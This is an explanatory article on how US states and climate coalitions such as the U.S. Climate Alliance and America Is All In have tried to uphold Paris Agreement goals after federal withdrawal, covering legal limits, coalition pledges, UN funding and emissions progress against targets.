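# US states and subnational coalitions sustaining international commitments after federal withdrawal

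## What happens when Washington leaves an agreement, and what can a state do?

In the United States, the president conducts foreign policy, and the fifty states have no formal part in it. A president can take the country out of many international agreements without asking Congress. When that happens, some states, cities and companies promise to keep meeting the agreement's terms. The largest case concerns the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord under which nearly every country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. President Donald Trump has taken the United States out of it twice, and both times coalitions of businesses and subnational governments, such as states and cities, declared that they would keep to its goals. California and some other states have since passed safety laws for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), so the question of what states can do after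 a federal withdrawal now also arises for international commitments on AI.

### Joining and leaving without the Senate

*Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan 2018), written for Congress, describes three forms a pact between the United States and other countries can take. Under US law, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president makes it without the Senate, relying on an existing statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. A political commitment has no legal force, though breaking it may have political consequences. Most of the binding agreements in the country's history are executive agreements, and less than a tenth are treaties. Barack Obama's administration treated the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement, and a later president could leave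 on the same authority. Congress never passed a law to carry out the agreement. Administrations that wanted to meet its goals used older statutes such as the Clean Air Act, so the exit did not by itself repeal any domestic law.

The Paris Agreement, which sits under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), requires less of a country than the political argument over membership might suggest. Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement* requires each party to submit a nationally determined contribution, an emissions target that it sets for itself, and to submit a more ambitious one every five years. The party must pursue domestic measures aimed at the target, but no clause obliges it to meet the target, and the compliance committee must work in a "non-punitive" way. The reporting duties are firmer. Each party must supply an inventory of its national emissions and the information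 needed to track its progress, and technical experts review both. Developed countries must also help pay for developing countries' efforts to cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate, but this duty is collective, and the agreement does not fix any one country's share.

US targets have therefore changed with the presidency. After the country rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, Joe Biden's administration committed it to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 50 to 52 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In December 2024, a month before leaving office, Biden added a target of 61 to 66 per cent below 2005 levels by 2035.

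### The exits and the return

Leaving takes time. Under Article 28 a country has to wait until three years after the agreement entered into force for it before it can give notice, and the exit takes effect a year after the notice at the earliest. The convention has the same rule. The gaps between announcement and departure come from these clauses:

| Exit | Announcement | Formal notice | Effect |
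|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, first exit | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Climate convention (UNFCCC) | 7 January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement lasted 107 days. Biden signed the instrument of acceptance on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February. The state coalitions date from June 2017, so for more than three years they worked alongside a federal government that had renounced the agreement but was still a party to it.

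The second exit was faster because the three-year waiting period had already ended. Trump declared in his January 2025 order that the United States would consider the withdrawal effective as soon as it gave notice. The UN still applied the one-year rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025). By early December 2026, the country had been outside the Paris Agreement for more than ten months, roughly three times as long as in the first absence.

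The United States has now decided to leave the convention as well, which no other country has ever done. The departure takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the notice that the Secretary-General sent out as keeper of the treaty. Until then the United States remains a party to the convention, though not to Paris. Only parties to the convention may join Paris, so a future president would have to rejoin both, with waiting periods of 90 days for the convention and 30 for Paris. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, estimate that a president who took office in January 2029 could have the country back in both within 120 days.

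That estimate assumes that the president would not need a new Senate vote, but the law on this is less settled than it is for Paris. The convention is a treaty under the US Constitution, and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1992. The Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but not how it leaves them. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ended the case without deciding whether he had the power to do so. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues for a "mirror image rule", under which leaving would take the same kind of approval as joining. No court has adopted it. Nevitt and Patel expect the exit to stand, and they think a later president could rely on the 1992 vote to rejoin, because the Senate did not limit its consent to a single period of membership.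 If they are right, the gap that the states are trying to fill can close after one presidential election and reopen after another.

Democratic politicians already speak as if the federal withdrawal were temporary. The federal government stayed away from COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Governors, members of Congress and former officials went anyway, though none of them could speak for the United States in the negotiations. They promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*).

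### Why a state cannot take the vacant seat

Under Article 20, Paris is open to "States and regional economic integration organizations" that belong to the convention. "States" here means countries. In the convention, the United Nations (1992) defined a regional economic integration organization as one "constituted by sovereign States of a given region", to which those states have given authority over the subject. The European Union joined that way. A coalition of two dozen American states could not, even though its economy would be larger than that of most countries, because states like California and New York are not sovereign in that sense. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's press release *Weak Trump retreats from Paris Agreement as California leads climate action* (2026) presents California as filling a leadership void but concedes that joining Paris formally requires federal action.

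States have a lesser place in the system. In the decision that adopted the agreement, the United Nations (2015) counted "cities and other subnational authorities" among the "non-Party stakeholders" whose efforts it wanted to encourage. A qualified body, governmental or not, can attend the meetings as a non-voting observer unless a third of the parties present object. The convention's secretariat keeps a public registry of the contributions that parties submit, and expert reviewers examine parties' reports. A state can copy much of this by setting its own target and publishing an inventory of its emissions, but the agreement does not assign UN reviewers to check it. A state also does not take over the American share of the duty to finance poorer countries, though its legislature may choose to send money.

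Other countries can hope that the states will lower emissions. Jess Gasper Jr., the environment minister of the Marshall Islands, told reporters at COP31 that his country looked to the United States for leadership, and added, "State and local decisions can make a major difference."

### What a state controls

The Constitution gives the national government a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. A state legislature needs no permission from Washington to pass laws on health, safety, land use or most business within its borders, and these areas include much of what determines emissions. State utility commissions regulate the companies that sell electricity to homes and decide what those companies may charge for new power plants. State air regulators limit pollution from factories. State and local building codes govern how much energy a new house wastes.

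States can also influence companies through their purchasing and through access to their markets. California limits the carbon emitted in making the structural steel and certain other materials it buys for public works, and suppliers must meet those limits to win contracts. Rules on market access also affect companies that never deal with the state's government. A firm that imports electricity into California must account for the emissions from generating it, even if it was generated in another state. California is the world's fourth largest economy, according to Newsom's office, so manufacturers have a strong reason to meet its rules, and sometimes to build everything to the same standard. A small state has the same legal powers but much less economic influence.

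None of these tools gives a state power over matters that belong to the national government. A state cannot set tariffs, command the armed forces, or direct federal agencies. It also cannot make other states follow its example, so the results depend heavily on how many states join.

### Four forms of promise

A state that wants to keep to an agreement can say so in several ways, which differ in who could hold it to that commitment.

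The lightest option is a public pledge. In January 2025 the U.S. Climate Alliance, a coalition of governors, wrote to Simon Stiell, the head of the convention's secretariat, to reaffirm two dozen states' commitment to the Paris Agreement's goals. America Is All In (2026), a broader coalition of states, cities, businesses and other institutions, cited the letter as evidence that state and local governments remained steadfast. Nobody could enforce the pledge in court, and a new governor could drop it on the first day in office. Its force is political, since voters and foreign governments can hold the people who signed to it.

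A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of intentions shared by two or more parties, who normally draft it so that it is not legally binding. California signed MOUs with Chile, Colombia and Nigeria around COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025. The one with Chile covers the exchange of information and cooperation on cutting methane, a potent greenhouse gas. Some MOUs lead to action. Under a 2023 memorandum on wildfires, British Columbia sent incident management experts to the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in 2025, and California sent crews to British Columbia during its fire season that year. This account comes from Governor Newsom's office, which had every reason to pick its best examples. Mutual help with fires is also an easy case, because both sides gain from it at once. An MOU under which one side carried a burden for years would be a harder test.

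A statute is a much stronger promise. California's Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006 required the state to bring its emissions back to their 1990 level by 2020, and a 2016 law set a limit 40 per cent below that level for 2030. Regulators can penalise companies that break the rules made under such laws, and a governor cannot repeal the laws alone. Both laws are older than the first exit from Paris, so they did not depend on American membership. But the promise is to the state's own people. It gives foreign governments no rights, and the legislature can amend or repeal it whenever it has the votes.

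In the fourth form, a state coordinates its statute with a foreign government's. California and the Canadian province of Quebec each cap emissions by law and require companies to hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit. Since 2014 their carbon markets have had a linkage, meaning each accepts the other's allowances, so a company in Quebec can comply with an allowance that California issued. Each government still makes its own laws, but a retreat by one would now disturb prices and companies in the other. This gives a state a reason to hesitate before retreating, and its partner a reason to object if it does.

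Federal law limits what states can do. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. In statutory preemption, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation displaces the state law. In foreign-affairs preemption, state law gives way because it conflicts with federal foreign policy or enters a field reserved to the federal government. The Constitution also restricts agreements by states. The state treaty ban (Article I, section 10, clause 1) forbids states to enter any treaty, alliance or confederation. The Compact Clause (clause 3 of the same section) requires a state to get Congress's consent for an agreement or compact with another state or a foreign power, although courts have not applied it to every agreement its wording might cover.

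These limits affect the four forms differently. A governor's pledge changes no law, so preemption has little to displace. An ordinary statute involves no foreign partner, so it raises no problem under the two clauses, but Congress can override it when acting within its own powers. An MOU does involve a foreign partner, and the usual defence is that it is not binding. A coordinated statute is open to challenge on both grounds: federal law may displace it, and it may count as an agreement with a foreign power. It would make a state's promise most credible abroad, but it also gives the federal government the most grounds for a challenge.

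## Who formed the climate coalitions, and what did their members promise?

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and within weeks three groups had formed to uphold its goals. Governors founded the U.S. Climate Alliance. Mayors, companies and universities, along with some governors, signed a declaration called We Are Still In. America's Pledge, a project of the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg and California's then governor Jerry Brown, set out to measure what all of them were doing. We Are Still In and America's Pledge merged in 2021 into America Is All In, which now works alongside the Alliance.

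### The U.S. Climate Alliance

Brown, Andrew Cuomo of New York and Jay Inslee of Washington formed the Alliance on the day of Trump's announcement, according to America Is All In's *Our Story*. A State of Maryland (2024) report to the state legislature lists three commitments that governors make when they join. They promise to carry out policies that advance the goals of the Paris Agreement, aiming to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, to report their progress to the rest of the world, and to speed up policies that reduce carbon pollution and promote clean energy. An earlier State of Maryland report gives a longer version of these commitments, with later targets and added aims such as resilience to climate change.

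The Alliance has taken its targets from the federal government. Its 2025 target was the one the Obama administration had submitted under the Paris Agreement. In April 2021 the governors followed Biden in promising to cut emissions by at least 50 to 52 per cent by 2030, and they added a pledge to reach net zero, where removals balance any remaining emissions, by 2050 at the latest (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2021). On 19 December 2024, the day Biden announced a national target of 61 to 66 per cent for 2035, the Alliance adopted the same range, which Wisconsin Conservation Voters (2024), an advocacy group, welcomed. When Trump returned to office a month later, the governors were left with federal targets that had been set for a country with a federal climate policy. Their letter to the UN that January credited federal funding, as well as state policies, for their recent progress.

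The governors promised to meet all of these targets as a group, so a state whose emissions rise has not missed an individual target. A member that falls short risks criticism at home and abroad but faces no penalty.

Two legislatures tried to make membership harder to abandon. Maryland's law required the governor to join the Alliance by July 2018 and allows the governor to withdraw only if the legislature passes a law approving it. The governor must also report to two legislative committees every year on the state's work in the Alliance. New Jersey had stayed out under its Republican governor, Chris Christie, but his Democratic successor, Phil Murphy, signed a law requiring the state to join. The Alliance had 15 states and Puerto Rico at the time, according to AP's *New Jersey To Uphold Paris Climate Pact Under New Law*. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act requiring New Jersey to join the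 United States Climate Alliance* (2018) goes further than Maryland's law on paper, because it requires the state to "uphold the Paris Climate Accord" and to lower emissions in line with the Alliance's goals, but its only operative sentence contains no figure, deadline or penalty.

These laws therefore do more to keep a state in the Alliance than to make it cut emissions. Maryland's firm duty to cut emissions comes from a separate statute, the Climate Solutions Now Act of 2022, which requires a 60 per cent cut from 2006 levels by 2031 and net zero by 2045. These targets are stricter than anything the Alliance asks for, and they would still apply if the Alliance closed.

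The Alliance meets its reporting commitment by publishing an annual update on the group's emissions that draws on independent analysis (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2025). It needs a common method because the states measure emissions differently. Maryland measures its progress from 2006, while the Alliance uses 2005. Maryland also compares the warming effect of different gases over 20 years, which gives methane more weight than the 100-year comparison in the national inventory. It is less clear who the update is for. The co-chairs enclosed their latest report in a letter to Stiell and offered to work with him on "the most impactful ways" to keep reporting (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2025). A country that belongs to the Paris Agreement doesn't need to make such an offer, because the agreement specifies what it must report.

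The U.S. Climate Alliance's permanent staff, the secretariat, convenes working groups, gives states technical advice, coordinates their responses to federal rules and pays for extra climate staff in state governments, according to the Alliance's *Member Support*. The United Nations Foundation, a charity separate from the UN, acts as fiscal sponsor, meaning it receives grants on the Alliance's behalf. The Hewlett Foundation's *United Nations Foundation* records one such grant, of $500,000 for 15 months. The governors elect their own co-chairs. Janet Mills of Maine was the first co-chair from outside the three founding states, according to the State of Maine's *Governor Mills Elected Co-Chair of U.S. Climate Alliance*. Maryland received several grants from the Alliance in 2024, and losing such help is probably the closest thing to a material cost that a departing state would face.

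At the end of 2024 the Alliance had 22 states and two territories, Guam and Puerto Rico, according to the State of Maryland. The western members were Washington, Oregon, California, Hawaii, Arizona, New Mexico and Colorado, and the midwestern members were Wisconsin, Minnesota, Michigan and Illinois. The rest were in the east: Maine, Vermont, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland and North Carolina. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2026) still counted 24 governors in March 2026, representing about 55 per cent of the US population and 60 per cent of its economy. Members' share of US emissions was about 40 per cent in 2021, when the Hewlett Foundation made its grant. Most American emissions therefore come from places whose governors have made no promise to the Alliance, including Texas and Florida.

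### We Are Still In

The second group was much broader and asked less of its members. On 4 June 2017, about 1,200 mayors, governors, university presidents and business leaders released the *Open letter to the international community and parties to the Paris Agreement* (2017). They pledged to "continue to support climate action to meet the Paris Agreement". They said that, in the absence of leadership from Washington, they would pursue ambitious climate goals and work together to keep the United States a global leader in reducing emissions. They also promised to stay engaged with other countries to help hold warming below 2°C.

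The letter gives no emissions target for any signatory, no date and no method of checking. Its signatories said they would provide "the leadership necessary to meet our Paris commitment", which is vaguer than the commitment to pursue the US target under Paris described in America Is All In's history. But when Bloomberg sent the declaration to the UN that month, he said he was confident that the signatories and others would together cut US carbon emissions by 26 per cent by 2025.

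The list of signatories grew quickly because members had so little to agree to. It nearly doubled by the end of June 2017. Tribal nations and faith organisations joined that autumn, and hospitals, museums and zoos followed in 2018. America Is All In puts the eventual total at more than 4,000 leaders. In 2018 the coalition opened an online platform where members could record measurable steps they were taking. More than 1,000 institutions used it, well short of the full list. Recording these steps went further than signing, but it was voluntary, and a company that signed in 2017 and then did nothing broke no rule and did not have to explain why.

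### America's Pledge

Bloomberg wanted to show other governments what the signatories' commitments amounted to. In a letter to the UN Secretary-General and Patricia Espinosa, then the UN climate chief, he argued that cities, states, businesses and civil society make most of the decisions that drive American climate action, and that the federal government should ideally coordinate and support them (Bloomberg, *America's Pledge*, 2017). He announced that he would add up these groups' efforts and eventually submit a "Societal Nationally Determined Contribution", according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mike Bloomberg Sends Statement to the United Nations*. The name deliberately echoed that of the official targets under the Paris Agreement.

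Bloomberg's foundation ran the project with the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, and the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability. The World Resources Institute, another research organisation, also contributed. The analysts gathered the climate actions of states, cities and companies and estimated their combined effect on national emissions. Adding up such actions can count the same reduction twice, for example when a state requires its utilities to supply clean power and a city in that state promises to buy it. A later report, released at the 2019 UN climate conference in Madrid, set out a path to 2030 in which states, cities and businesses would lead.

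America Is All In writes that Bloomberg and Brown submitted the pledge to the UN "on behalf of the U.S.", but they had no power to act for the country. Their document could inform other governments but not replace the federal target. Espinosa welcomed the initiative, which gave it publicity and some standing but no legal status.

The *United States Climate Alliance* entry in the Climate Initiatives Platform, a directory of climate projects, lists America's Pledge as the body that handled measurement, reporting and verification for both the Alliance and We Are Still In. This verification was fairly weak because Bloomberg's foundation was checking a movement that Bloomberg was promoting, and the analysts could not order a state or a company to do anything. America's Pledge promised only to count and report, and there were no consequences if the totals fell short.

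### America Is All In

We Are Still In and America's Pledge merged on 19 February 2021, the day the United States formally returned to the Paris Agreement. Although the federal withdrawal that had brought them together was over, they continued as a partner of the new administration and lobbied for climate legislation. In April 2021 the coalition's analysts published a report on how the country could halve its emissions by 2030, shortly before Biden announced his own 2030 target. More than 150 members met federal lawmakers in 2021 to press for climate spending. In 2024 the coalition held over a dozen workshops on what the next national target should be.

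America Is All In already existed when Trump ordered the second exit, and it published statements from its members and partners the same day (America Is All In, 2025). Their promises vary widely. Denver's public schools have a plan to cut their emissions by at least 90 per cent by 2050. The Minnesota Marine Art Museum said it was adding a curator for clean water and climate. Several universities spoke mainly of teaching and research. These promises may all be worthwhile, but they commit members to different things, and it would be hard to say what would breach some of them.

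The coalition itself aims to halve US emissions by 2030, cut them by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035 and bring them to net zero by 2050. It has nearly 5,000 members, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *America Is All In*, and says they represent 63 per cent of the population and 74 per cent of the economy. A city or company adds to these shares based on its size, however strict or loose its plans are. No member is accountable for the national emissions total. As with We Are Still In, a member that gives up its plans faces bad publicity at most, unless a law or contract requires it to carry them out.

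The coalition's leadership has become more political since the second withdrawal. In January 2025 its leaders were Bloomberg, Inslee (by then out of office), Mayor Vi Lyles of Charlotte, Lisa Jackson of Apple and Gina McCarthy, Biden's former climate adviser. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and Mayor Justin Bibb of Cleveland joined as co-chairs the next month. By November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California was co-chair with Pritzker and Bibb, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders* (2026). The coalition appointed its first executive director, Chris Wheat, in April 2026.

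### Counting emissions without the federal government

In January 2025 Bloomberg Philanthropies promised that it and other American funders would ensure that the country's funding and reporting obligations to the UN climate secretariat were met. Reporting mostly requires data, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to compile the national greenhouse gas inventory. Because researchers expected a gap in the official figures, the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability built its own inventory following the EPA's earlier method, according to Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026 Technical Appendix* (2026). Rhodium, a research firm, now uses that inventory for emissions from 2005 to 2024.

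This is a serious replacement for anyone who wants to know how much the United States emits, but it still partly depends on the federal government. Rhodium projects future emissions by adapting a model that the federal Energy Information Administration uses for its annual outlook. A university's inventory also lacks the standing of one that a party to the Paris Agreement submits.

The coalitions have kept Biden's 2035 target, but this does not replace a national target. The Alliance applies Biden's target only to its members, and its governors cannot set targets for other states, such as Texas. America Is All In applies it to the whole country, which its members do not govern.

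### Paying the UN climate secretariat

Governments fund the secretariat's core budget, and the United States owes the largest share, 22 per cent. Its required payment for 2024 was 7.2 million euros, according to The Star's *Bloomberg philanthropy to cover U.S. climate dues after Paris withdrawal* (2025). A foundation of Bloomberg's size can manage this sum, which helps explain why this gap was among the first to be filled. The foundation committed about $15 million to the secretariat between 2017 and 2020, according to The Hill's *Bloomberg charity to cover UN funds revoked with Paris Agreement withdrawal*. It did not specify an amount when it made its new promise in 2025.

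Governments have since agreed on a core budget of 81.5 million euros for 2026 and 2027, ThePrint reported, which puts the American share at about 18 million euros over the two years. The clearest record of Bloomberg's payments is the UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026), which lists donations up to 31 August 2026. It shows $12.05 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies, almost a third of everything the fund had received that year and nearly twice as much as Germany, the largest government donor, gave.

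This fund holds voluntary donations for particular projects and is separate from the core budget. In November 2025, however, Stiell had announced that Bloomberg would fill the gap in the core budget, according to Table.Media's *UNFCCC budget* (2025). The distinction may matter little to the secretariat, because the project fund has had the larger shortfall. At the end of 2025 the core budget for the previous two years was fully funded, while the project fund had received only 60 per cent of what it needed, by the UNFCCC's figures. But a donation to projects does not settle a government's dues, and a donor can stop giving. The secretariat was short of government money in mid-May 2026, when 148 parties had not fully paid their core contributions for the year, according to the UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026).

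Bloomberg's money helps keep the UN's climate offices and meetings running, but it does not replace public climate finance for poorer countries. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that the federal government has halted its funding for vulnerable countries. The coalitions' main pledges concern emissions at home, and none of them commits members to make up the lost aid.

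### Going to the conferences

American states and cities had their own presence at the UN climate talks well before the federal government stopped attending. At COP23 in November 2017, We Are Still In opened a U.S. Climate Action Center and helped stage 44 events there. Two years later Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, led a congressional delegation to Madrid under the coalition's banner.

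The federal government sent no delegation to COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, not "even a note-taker", according to the Governor of California's *As Trump leaves America’s seat empty, Governor Newsom leads California delegation* (2026). The United States could have taken part, because its second exit had not yet taken effect and it was still a party to the Paris Agreement. Governors Michelle Lujan Grisham of New Mexico and Tony Evers of Wisconsin met Stiell at a related forum for local leaders in Rio de Janeiro. California sent a delegation to Belém, where it signed a wildfire partnership with the Brazilian state of Pará.

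The unofficial US presence was larger a year later at COP31 in Antalya, where more than 120 US elected officials took part, according to Moorhead's *COP31* (2026). A 19-member congressional delegation also went, and Representative Sean Casten of Illinois said it would play an "important diplomatic function", according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026). Berwyn's *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (2026) reported that the delegation hoped to rebuild the country's credibility. Newsom brought the heads of the state's air pollution and electricity regulators, along with his secretaries for natural resources and agriculture. He met Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, signed a memorandum with Portugal and spoke with the Dutch climate envoy at America Is All In's pavilion.

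Foreign ministers who wanted to talk to American officials could find plenty, including some who run large climate programmes. But these officials had no vote and lacked a party's power to object to a text. That power matters at least as much as a vote because the talks normally proceed by consensus. A governor can argue with delegates between sessions but cannot block a decision or offer a national concession in return for another country's. Yaw Bediako Osafo, a Ghanaian negotiator who leads a group of African countries, told Gelles and Friedman that whenever the United States' turn to speak came, "we all listened".

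## Did the coalition states cut emissions, and how much did the coalitions add?

Between 2005 and 2023, greenhouse gas emissions fell by 24 per cent in the U.S. Climate Alliance's member states and by 16 per cent in the rest of the country. The members are close to their 2025 target but far behind the pace needed for 2030. The coalitions' contribution to the fall is harder to measure, because the Alliance was formed in 2017, twelve years into the period, and states that never joined also benefited from cheap gas, cheaper renewables and federal subsidies.

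### How the Alliance counts

The 24 per cent figure comes from a U.S. Climate Alliance update (2025), which uses Rhodium Group's analysis of data from the EPA and the Energy Information Administration. The EPA released its 2023 numbers in response to a freedom of information request, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, published them in May 2025. The 24 per cent figure is for net emissions, so it subtracts the carbon that forests and other land absorb, which in the member states was about 15 per cent of gross emissions in 2023.

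In March 2026, the U.S. Climate Alliance still gave 2023 as the latest year for its emissions data (*Alliance Governors Spotlight Action to Slash Climate Pollution, Energy Costs*, 2026). The University of Maryland's replacement for the EPA inventory has more recent national data, covering every year from 1990 to 2024 (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, 2026).

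Measuring from 2005 makes the record look better because American emissions were then near their peak, which came in 2007, according to the DDP Initiative's *United States*. The country's net emissions in 2023 were 19 per cent below their 2005 level but only 4 per cent below their 1990 level. The Alliance used 2005 because it took over the Obama administration's target, not to flatter its members.

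Revisions to the data also make progress look faster than it was. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2023) reported a cut of 18 per cent by 2021, and the U.S. Climate Alliance (2024) reported 19 per cent by 2022. The current figure, for 2023, is five points above that 19 per cent, but two of those points come from new data and methods, which raised the estimate for 2022 to 21 per cent. Emissions fell by 3.5 per cent between 2022 and 2023.

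National figures vary for a similar reason. CBS News reported that US emissions in 2023 were about 17 per cent below 2005 levels, while the Alliance gives 19 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is for gross emissions, before subtracting what the land absorbs. The national targets are for net emissions, so the 19 per cent figure is the right one to compare with them.

### Where the cuts came from

Most of the long-term fall came from electricity, according to the U.S. Climate Alliance's *Pressing Forward* (2025), its annual report:

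| Sector | Share of members' emissions, 2023 | Change since 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 34% | down 17% |
| Electricity | 20% | down 45% |
| Buildings | 20% | households down 15%, commercial buildings roughly flat |
| Industry | 10% | down 19% |

Methane leaks from oil and gas make up another 8 per cent, as do agriculture and waste. Members added nearly 200 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2005 and 2023, and by 2023 they got 48 per cent of their electricity from carbon-free sources. The Alliance describes the shift to cleaner power as consistent with national trends, so the shift is weak evidence that the members did something unusual.

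Members' transport emissions fell by 17 per cent while those in the rest of the country stayed flat. The Alliance credits its members' policies and notes that 70 per cent of the country's registered zero-emission vehicles are in its states. Those vehicles can explain only part of the gap, because they were still a small share of all cars on the road in 2023. Population growth also matters, because Texas and Florida, which are outside the Alliance, have grown much faster than New York or Illinois, and more people usually means more driving.

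Some of the recent fall in emissions was due to the weather. Households in member states emitted 7 per cent less in 2023 than in 2022 because a warm late winter and early spring reduced their need for heating. Land outside the Alliance now absorbs 5 per cent less carbon than in 2005, while the members' forests and farmland absorb about as much as they did then. This slightly widens the gap in net emissions between members and non-members without any change in how much fuel people burn.

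### The 2025 target

The Alliance's target for 2025 is an emissions cut of 26 to 28 per cent, and it now measures itself against the lower figure. In its annual report, it described the 24 per cent cut reached in 2023 as "within the margin of error" of success. Members needed to cut two more percentage points in two years, slightly slower than their average pace since 2005.

But US emissions rose by 2.4 per cent in 2025, while the economy grew by 1.9 per cent, according to Rhodium's early estimate in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026). Buildings and power stations caused most of the increase, partly because a colder winter raised demand for heating. The United States was the only major economy where emissions rose dramatically that year, according to NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in US climate pollution* (2026).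 If members' emissions moved with the country's, they probably ended 2025 close to their 2023 level, and the Alliance narrowly missed its target. California, its largest member, may have done better, at least in 2024, when the state's emissions fell by 3.9 per cent and its economy grew by 3.2 per cent, according to its governor.

The country as a whole missed the target. Gaffney and King put its 2025 emissions at 18 per cent below 2005 levels, well short of the 26 per cent cut in carbon emissions that Bloomberg was confident of in 2017.

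### The gap to 2030

For 2030 the members promised a cut of at least 50 per cent. Measured in percentage points of their 2005 emissions, the pace they need works out as follows:

- Past pace: 24 points in 18 years, or about 1.3 points a year.
- Pace needed: 26 more points in the 7 years from 2023 to 2030, or about 3.7 points a year.
- Ratio: 3.7 divided by 1.3 is about 2.8.

Members would therefore have to cut emissions nearly three times as fast every year until 2030 as they have since 2005. Even in 2023, a good year, they cut emissions by about three percentage points, which is slower than that pace.

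The Alliance's own consultants do not expect this to happen. E3 (2025), a firm that models energy systems, estimated members' future emissions under three sets of assumptions. The first keeps every federal policy that was in force in January 2025, at the end of Biden's term. The second removes the main federal policies that the Trump administration has targeted, even where lawsuits are still pending. Both include existing state policies. The third starts from the second and assumes that all members adopt measures that at least one of them is already carrying out or considering.

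| Members' emissions below 2005 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 50–52% | 61–66% |
| Biden's federal policies kept | 39% | 48% |
| Federal policies rolled back | 34% | 39% |
| Rollbacks, plus collective state action | – | about 51% |

The last figure follows from E3's finding that collective action would put 2035 emissions at roughly 1,325 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 20 per cent below the rollback case. If every member adopted the whole package, the Alliance would therefore reach its 2030 target about five years late.

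The table also shows that, with the federal rollbacks, members fall 16 points short of the lower end of their 2030 target. They would have fallen eleven points short even with Biden's laws and large federal subsidies in place, because they had promised far more than those laws and their own would deliver. The rollbacks account for the other five points. Governors are right that the rollbacks will slow them down, especially in states without strong clean energy standards of their own.

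Individual members show the same problem. Connecticut's emissions have fallen, but new projections suggest that the state will probably miss its 2030 target (Pennello, 2026, *CT greenhouse gas emissions are down, but not by enough*). Colorado's emissions in 2023 were about 16 per cent below their 2005 level, according to Westword. That reduction is no better than the average for states outside the Alliance, though the comparison is rough because state inventories use different methods.

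Defenders of the coalitions can fairly argue that the targets were never forecasts. The governors matched the national target to show other countries that part of the United States still accepted it, and an ambitious number can help a governor get a law through the legislature. This argument reasonably justifies setting a high target in 2021, but it is weaker in 2026, with four years left and the Alliance's own modelling pointing to 34 per cent.

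### What the lead over other states is worth

Members cut their emissions by eight percentage points more than non-members did. The effect on the national total depends on the members' share of US emissions, which is about 40 per cent now and works out at about 43 per cent in 2005. Had members cut by only 16 per cent, as non-members did, national emissions would have fallen by about 16 per cent instead of 19.

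Those three points reflect all the differences between members and other states over 18 years, including laws members passed long before 2017, their mix of industries and migration. The coalitions' own contribution is probably a fraction of that. It could exceed three points only if members would otherwise have cut less than the rest of the country, or if their example led other states to cut more.

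### Separating the coalitions from everything else

The states that joined the Alliance differed from other states before they joined. California passed its main climate law, the subject of a twentieth-anniversary report by Next 10 (2026), eleven years before the Alliance was formed. Ten north-eastern states began jointly limiting carbon from power stations in 2009 under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, and nine of them later joined the Alliance. Members have about 55 per cent of the US population and 40 per cent of its emissions, so their emissions per person are little more than half those of other states. A governor whose state already has such laws and a relatively clean economy gives up little by joining.

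This difference counts for the members as well as against them. Replacing an old coal plant is one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions, and states that still burned a lot of coal in 2005 had more of these cuts to make. Members led the rest of the country in cutting emissions even though many of them had fewer easy options left.

Market forces cut emissions everywhere. Gas became cheap after 2008 and displaced coal, which emits about twice as much carbon for the same electricity. Wind and solar power later became cheap too. In 2005 the Energy Information Administration expected carbon emissions from energy to grow by 21 per cent by 2021. In 2021 they were 36 per cent below that forecast. The Alliance attributes this to technology, markets and both federal and state policy, without estimating how much each contributed. Market forces still work against coal even though the federal government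 now supports it. Power companies are on course to emit less carbon in 2026 than in 2025 despite record demand, largely because they are burning less coal, according to Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use*.

Federal money also helped. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean power, electric cars and the factories that make them. Members used these subsidies heavily and also received more than $70 million in federal funds to plan and staff their climate programmes. In E3's scenarios, removing federal policies while keeping state laws raises members' 2035 emissions by an amount equal to 9% of their 2005 level. The DDP Initiative, which studies national routes to low emissions, credits American progress since 2015 to subnational leadership, market forces and occasional large federal policies, but does not say how much each contributed.

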